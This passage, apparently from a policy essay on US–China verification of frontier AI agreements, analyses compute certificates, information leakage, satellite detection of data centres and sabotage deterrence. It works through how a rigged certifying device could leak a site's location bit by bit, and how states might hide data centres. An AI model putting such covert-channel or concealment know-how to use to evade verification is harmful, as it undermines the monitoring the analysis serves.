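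Competence matters in the state that receives the certificate as well as in the certifier. If State A's rival has no agency that can follow the evidence and persuade its leaders, even a perfect certificate may not change their minds in a crisis. A similar lack of expertise may have hurt the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The Asia Society says the talks did not survive the change of American government mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them. It expects the new process to take at least one to two years and to begin with narrow measures on risks that both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse.

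Proposals for verification often skip this stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, says it does not cover how the United States and China would confirm that the other was policing its own companies properly. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a scheme before technical limits do.

Unofficial contacts have covered the subject in more detail. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, through official talks for sensitive matters and nongovernmental talks for the rest. If experts on both sides already used the same tests, they would have less to argue about when a certifier reported a score. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* records that in March 2026 researchers from the Safe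 AI Forum, an American organisation, met scholars at Fudan University and compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

At least one Chinese expert has publicly supported outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University calls for rigorous tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records afterwards, which someone besides the developer should also hold. Dong also says cryptography can already prove to an outsider, without revealing a model's weights or data, that something happened. Nobody has yet done this for a frontier training run.

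The fullest joint treatment is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include researchers based in the United States, China and Britain. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and do not rely on any one of them. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry.

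Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Joint development might do more for credibility than the choice of certifier, because each government's own engineers would have helped build the equipment and could vouch for it.

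## What a rival could still learn

If engineers from both countries build the equipment together, State A's rival will know exactly what the equipment measures and sends out. State A then has to consider what else the rival could learn from the certificate's content, its timing or absence, the inspections behind it, and the people who carry them out.

| Design | Content | Timing or absence | Inspection process | People |
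|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | A general conclusion, but longer reports may name sites | Missed visits, adverse findings | Addresses and layouts of all declared sites | Inspectors, analysts, Board members |
| Warhead-style barrier | A coloured light | A fault or a refusal to measure | The building and its routines | Inspectors |
| Capability test in an enclave | A band | When new models come up for testing | The model itself, if someone breaks the enclave | Code reviewers, cloud staff |
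| Neutral data centre | Short verdicts | Challenges that fail, or a decision to destroy the records | Address and hardware of the prover's own site | Engineers, human assessors |
| Sealed containers | Signs of tampering, compliance messages | Lost contact, traces of distant events | The route from the joint inspection site | Engineers, drivers |
| Network taps and a sealed room | Hashes, lists of checked hashes | The amount of traffic, disagreements between clusters | The address, and plain data inside the room | Guards, inspectors |
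| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proved statement, and usually the model's architecture | Late or missing proofs | Little beyond installing the taps | Guards, installers |
| Audited accounts | Percentages, perhaps chip types | Changes from one report to the next | The full job database | Auditors |

The designs differ most in what inspections and people can give away. An inspectorate has to share addresses and layouts with many people, which led to Iran's accusations and, in Iraq, to confirmed spying. Zero-knowledge proofs need far fewer outsiders. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another, so a spy would have to deceive colleagues as well as guards. But no design can stop the rival from noticing when an expected certificate doesn't arrive.

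### How much a coarse certificate can carry

A certificate with only five possible values can still give away a location if someone has rigged the device that issues it. A message with n possible values carries at most log₂(n) bits. For a monthly certificate with five bands, that comes to:

12 × log₂(5) ≈ 27.9 bits a year

Naming one square kilometre in a country of 9.6 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China, takes fewer:

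log₂(9,600,000) ≈ 23.2 bits

To use this channel, the rival's engineers would number every square kilometre in advance. The rigged device would convert the right square's number to base five and issue one digit a month as a band. Ten certificates would be enough, because five bands over ten months allow about 9.77 million combinations.

A rival that already has a list of possible targets needs much less information. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a list of 96 large AI data centres. With three certificates, a rival could identify any one of them, such as the one running State A's most important project.

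| Secret | Bits | Monthly certificates with five bands | Monthly yes-or-no certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 96 known data centres | 6.6 | 3 | 7 |
| One square kilometre in 9.6 million | 23.2 | 10 | 24 |
| One hectare in the same country | 29.8 | 13 | 30 |
| A 256-bit cryptographic key | 256 | 111 | 256 |

These figures are for a device that can issue any band. If State A's largest training run can only grow, a fall in the band would immediately look suspicious. Only 1,820 sequences of twelve bands never fall, so a choice among them conveys less than 11 bits, which is too little to identify a square kilometre but enough to pick a site from the list.

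State A can do better by calculating the band itself and blocking any certificate that differs, just as it would check the hashes from a network tap. The device could then only issue the true band or fail. This works for compute claims, because State A has the job logs, but not for a capability test with secret tasks, because State A can't repeat the grading. For such a test, several independently built enclaves would have to agree on the band before releasing it.

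The device should have no control over the rest of the message either. The message should have a fixed length and release time, with no free text or detailed error codes. Many digital signatures include a random number, in which a rigged device could hide far more than 28 bits, so the two sides should use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

A rival allowed to choose its own questions can learn protected information without a rigged device. Cankaya cites the protocol in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) for an AI auditor of private files. In that protocol, the verifier can use another AI system to break a broad question into many small true-or-false ones. A limit on the number of questions is meant to stop the verifier from extracting cryptographic keys or raw data.

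The right limit on questions, however, depends on how much information the secret contains. The auditor can also answer "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries up to two bits. Learning a 256-bit key would take at least 128 answers, but finding a location to within a square kilometre could take as few as 12. A limit of 100 questions would therefore protect the key but not the location. State A would be safer if both sides approved a short list of questions in advance and the files contained no addresses.

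### Deliberate faults

A device that cannot issue a false certificate can still fail to issue any certificate. In Cankaya's sealed room, the rival could block a verdict by making its computer give a different result from the others, then read the missing verdict as a signal. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Yen and Joye and counts each fault as a leak of one bit, so the two sides need a limit on faults.

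The limit must also account for how often the room reports, because the rival learns from the date of a fault as well as the fault itself. Suppose the room issues a verdict every day and the agreement tolerates three faults a year. There are about 8.1 million ways to place up to three faults in 365 days, which gives almost 23 bits, nearly enough to identify the square kilometre. With monthly verdicts and one tolerated fault, there are only 13 possibilities, or less than four bits.

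State A could reduce the leak further by having the room repeat a failed check until it gets an answer, and publish only the number of failures at the end of the year. If up to three faults were tolerated, there would be four possible totals, or two bits. State A could also replace the rival's computer after every fault and take the old one apart. But repeating checks delays the verdict, and a fault may be the first sign of cheating by State A. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

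### What an honest certificate reveals

A certificate can help an attacker even if nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose it reports, as a band, how much compute State A's largest training run has used so far, with boundaries at 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 × 10^26 FLOP. State A puts all 100,000 of its chips on one run, which adds about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The run passes 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after 72 days and 5 × 10^26 after 145.

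The rival can divide the width of the band by the time the run took to cross it:

2.5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 72 days ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

From the time between State A's two moves from one band to the next, a rival can tell that about 100,000 chips are working together and that they will pass the threshold in another 145 days. Monthly certificates would make this estimate rougher, because the rival would see the moves either two or three months apart. A yes-or-no certificate would reveal nothing about pace until the run passed the threshold, but it would also give no warning. State A therefore can't add bands for reassurance without revealing more about its schedule.

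In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that a series of certificates could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a record of when chips were down could show how reliable a country's computers are. Daley also warns that a rival may store the data and analyse them with better systems later. The number of hashes from a network tap would also show roughly how much traffic crossed the perimeter. State A could hide this by adding meaningless traffic, at some cost.

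A missing certificate may alarm the rival more than a bad one. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5% chance that State A has passed the threshold. It expects a state past the threshold to withhold the certificate every month, and a compliant state to miss one month in 20 because of faults. After one missing certificate, the rival should raise its estimate to 51%. If faults affected one month in five, one missing certificate would raise the estimate only to 21%, but two in a row would raise it to 57%.

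The two governments could therefore agree to skip some months at random. One gap would then cause less alarm, but a state with something to hide could not stay silent for long. Skipping months could also let a real violation go unnoticed for an extra month or two.

Making the certificates voluntary would not give State A much freedom to stay silent. A state in the lowest band has a strong reason to publish its certificate, so the rival will assume that a silent state is in a higher band. States in the second band then have a reason to publish too, to show that they are not in a higher one, and so on upwards.

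### When "close" would invite an attack

Certification can't reassure the rival with every possible result. If a result of "far" would reduce its suspicion, a result of "close" must increase it. Whether certification makes an attack more or less likely depends on what the rival would do without a certificate.

A certificate makes an attack on State A less likely if the rival would attack without one, and more likely if only uncertainty is holding the rival back. Suppose certificates are always correct and the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that State A is close to the threshold. If the rival would attack only when that chance exceeded 50%, it would hold back without a certificate. With one, there is a 30% chance that it learns State A is close and attacks. If it would instead attack at anything above 20%, it would attack without a certificate, and certification would reduce the chance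 of an attack from 100% to 30%.

When State A's run passes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival has 145 days to negotiate, threaten or impose sanctions. If State A had a million chips, the rival would have about two weeks, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might not wait for an explanation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage could become more stable if states combined better monitoring with limits on AI infrastructure, which would lengthen the time needed to reach a dangerous capability. On that view, State A should not agree to a "close" band until it has also agreed to a limit on its chips.

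Daley suggests that a rival could respond to a bad result without force, such as through closer inspection or by suspending access to markets. But Daley expects states to want mutual warning only if neither believes a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to warn anyone, and the laggard would have the strongest reason to attack once it learned of the lead.

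### What satellites and power supplies already show

The rival probably already knows where State A's large computing sites are, which would make much of this caution pointless for those sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation's list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Epoch uses commercial satellite images, permits, company statements and news reports, while an intelligence service also has spies and better satellites.

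Epoch's analysts distinguish AI data centres from warehouses by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They then use the number and size of the cooling units and fans to calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert this into electrical power and a number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Air-quality permits can also list every diesel generator and its capacity.

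China publishes less, but analysts can still track its sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first clearing of land in October 2023. Analysts judged that a building had started operating because coloured streaks in images of the site showed its cooling fans turning. They estimate that the site's capacity rose from the equivalent of 41,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026 to 81,000 in August, using 170 megawatts. A local government announcement helped them estimate when the next building would open.

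State A's 100,000 chips would probably be easy to find if they were in one place, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power. Splitting them among ten sites might not do much to hide them, because *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite. The paper considers detection intractable for much smaller sites.

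*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways a determined state could hide a data centre: building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that an underwater site could support training on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only in demanding conditions. Such a site would be much easier to detect during construction than once it was running, because few factories make the pressure vessels and outsiders can track the ships that lay power cables.

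Hiding a fixed amount of computing also gets easier as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, State A could get the same computing power from about 32 megawatts after three years, and they note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce more than that. At the frontier, however, computing has grown faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

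The satellite estimates are good enough for targeting but not for checking a threshold. Epoch says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 100,000 chips, an estimate within that range could be anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000, whereas in one of the earlier examples 7,300 hidden chips were enough to make State A's claim false. Errors can be much larger. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had confused two types of cooling equipment, and it noticed the mistake only because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size.

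### Which details are still worth hiding

An attacker with missiles or drones needs little more than an address, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike was enough to damage one of the sites. Leaving the addresses of State A's large sites out of a certificate would do almost nothing to prevent such an attack. The substations and cooling equipment, which would be obvious targets, are also visible from above.

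Covert sabotage requires information that satellites can't provide. To corrupt a training run without anyone noticing, the rival would have to know which machines were working on it, how they were connected, what software they ran and where the engineers kept saved copies. Knowing who had access and how the guards worked would also help. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites cannot see chips or other indoor hardware, and Epoch says it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use.

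Public estimates are also removing some of that uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing capacity that five leading American developers use, based partly on financial filings and the companies' own disclosures about power. These are totals for each company, so they do not show which building holds the most important run. That location is worth protecting because a rival that knew it could do serious damage with one attack instead of dozens.

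The locations of small and mobile sites are also worth hiding, especially if State A relies on them to survive a first strike, so leaks from sealed containers matter more than the leak of an address already on a public list. For its large sites, State A should put less effort into hiding their locations and more into keeping network diagrams, schedules and staff lists from inspectors who do not need them. A certificate designed this way would protect State A better against cyberattack than against bombing.

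### The observability critique

Satellites have made buildings easier to watch since AI Frontiers published its critique of sabotage deterrence in August 2025. But the critique also argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data may matter as much. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

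The critique also argues that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, that research is spread over too many laboratories to follow, and that spying may provoke the other side. False alarms and missed advances are both dangerous. A government might see a rival buy chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. If each side fears the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first.

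A certificate would help most with false alarms. The rival can see that a site like Horinger has doubled its capacity in three months, but not whether State A is using the new chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A certified account of how State A divides its compute would supply that fact. It would also reduce the rival's need to spy, though no government would stop spying altogether.

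Certification would help much less with sudden advances. A compute certificate would not have revealed DeepSeek's improvements, and a monthly capability test would be too slow if a system could go from harmless to decisive in a few days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence taking months to years, which would leave time to respond. If they are right, monthly certificates could be useful, but there is little evidence either way because nobody has observed such a step.

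### Daley's feedback loop

Daley doubts that better technology would settle the matter, drawing on three warnings from arms control. First, Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal secrets along with compliance. Second, tools that improve monitoring also improve spying, since AI can combine a certificate with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and power data. Third, Nancy Gallagher argues in her history of nuclear verification that politicians rather than engineers decide how much checking is enough.

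Daley adds that each problem makes the others worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more access and so revive the fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

The history of the nuclear test ban partly supports this account. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a complete ban also stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

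But assurance can sometimes increase without more disclosure. In the warhead comparison, repeating the test makes cheating easier to catch without showing the inspector anything new about a genuine warhead. In Cankaya's sealed room, the rival can check 3,000 records instead of 300 and still receive a verdict of the same length. Such designs weaken the loop where stricter checks lead to more spying, but they do not remove it. More frequent verdicts also give a rigged computer more chances to signal through faults, and an agreement cannot limit what the rival infers from its own satellites.

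Daley calls for what amounts to the same approach, termed "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed, rather than trust inspectors to ignore everything else. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile government.

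The delay before each check is harder to resolve. State A would like its records to be months old before anyone examines them. But Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied. Daley therefore wants checks during training, which would reveal a large run by State A while a rival could still sabotage it.

Daley proposes that both countries test candidate systems before they settle their positions, so that new doubts don't stall every negotiation. The tests would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. An international group of seismologists did something similar for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the test ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley says that is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which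 could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
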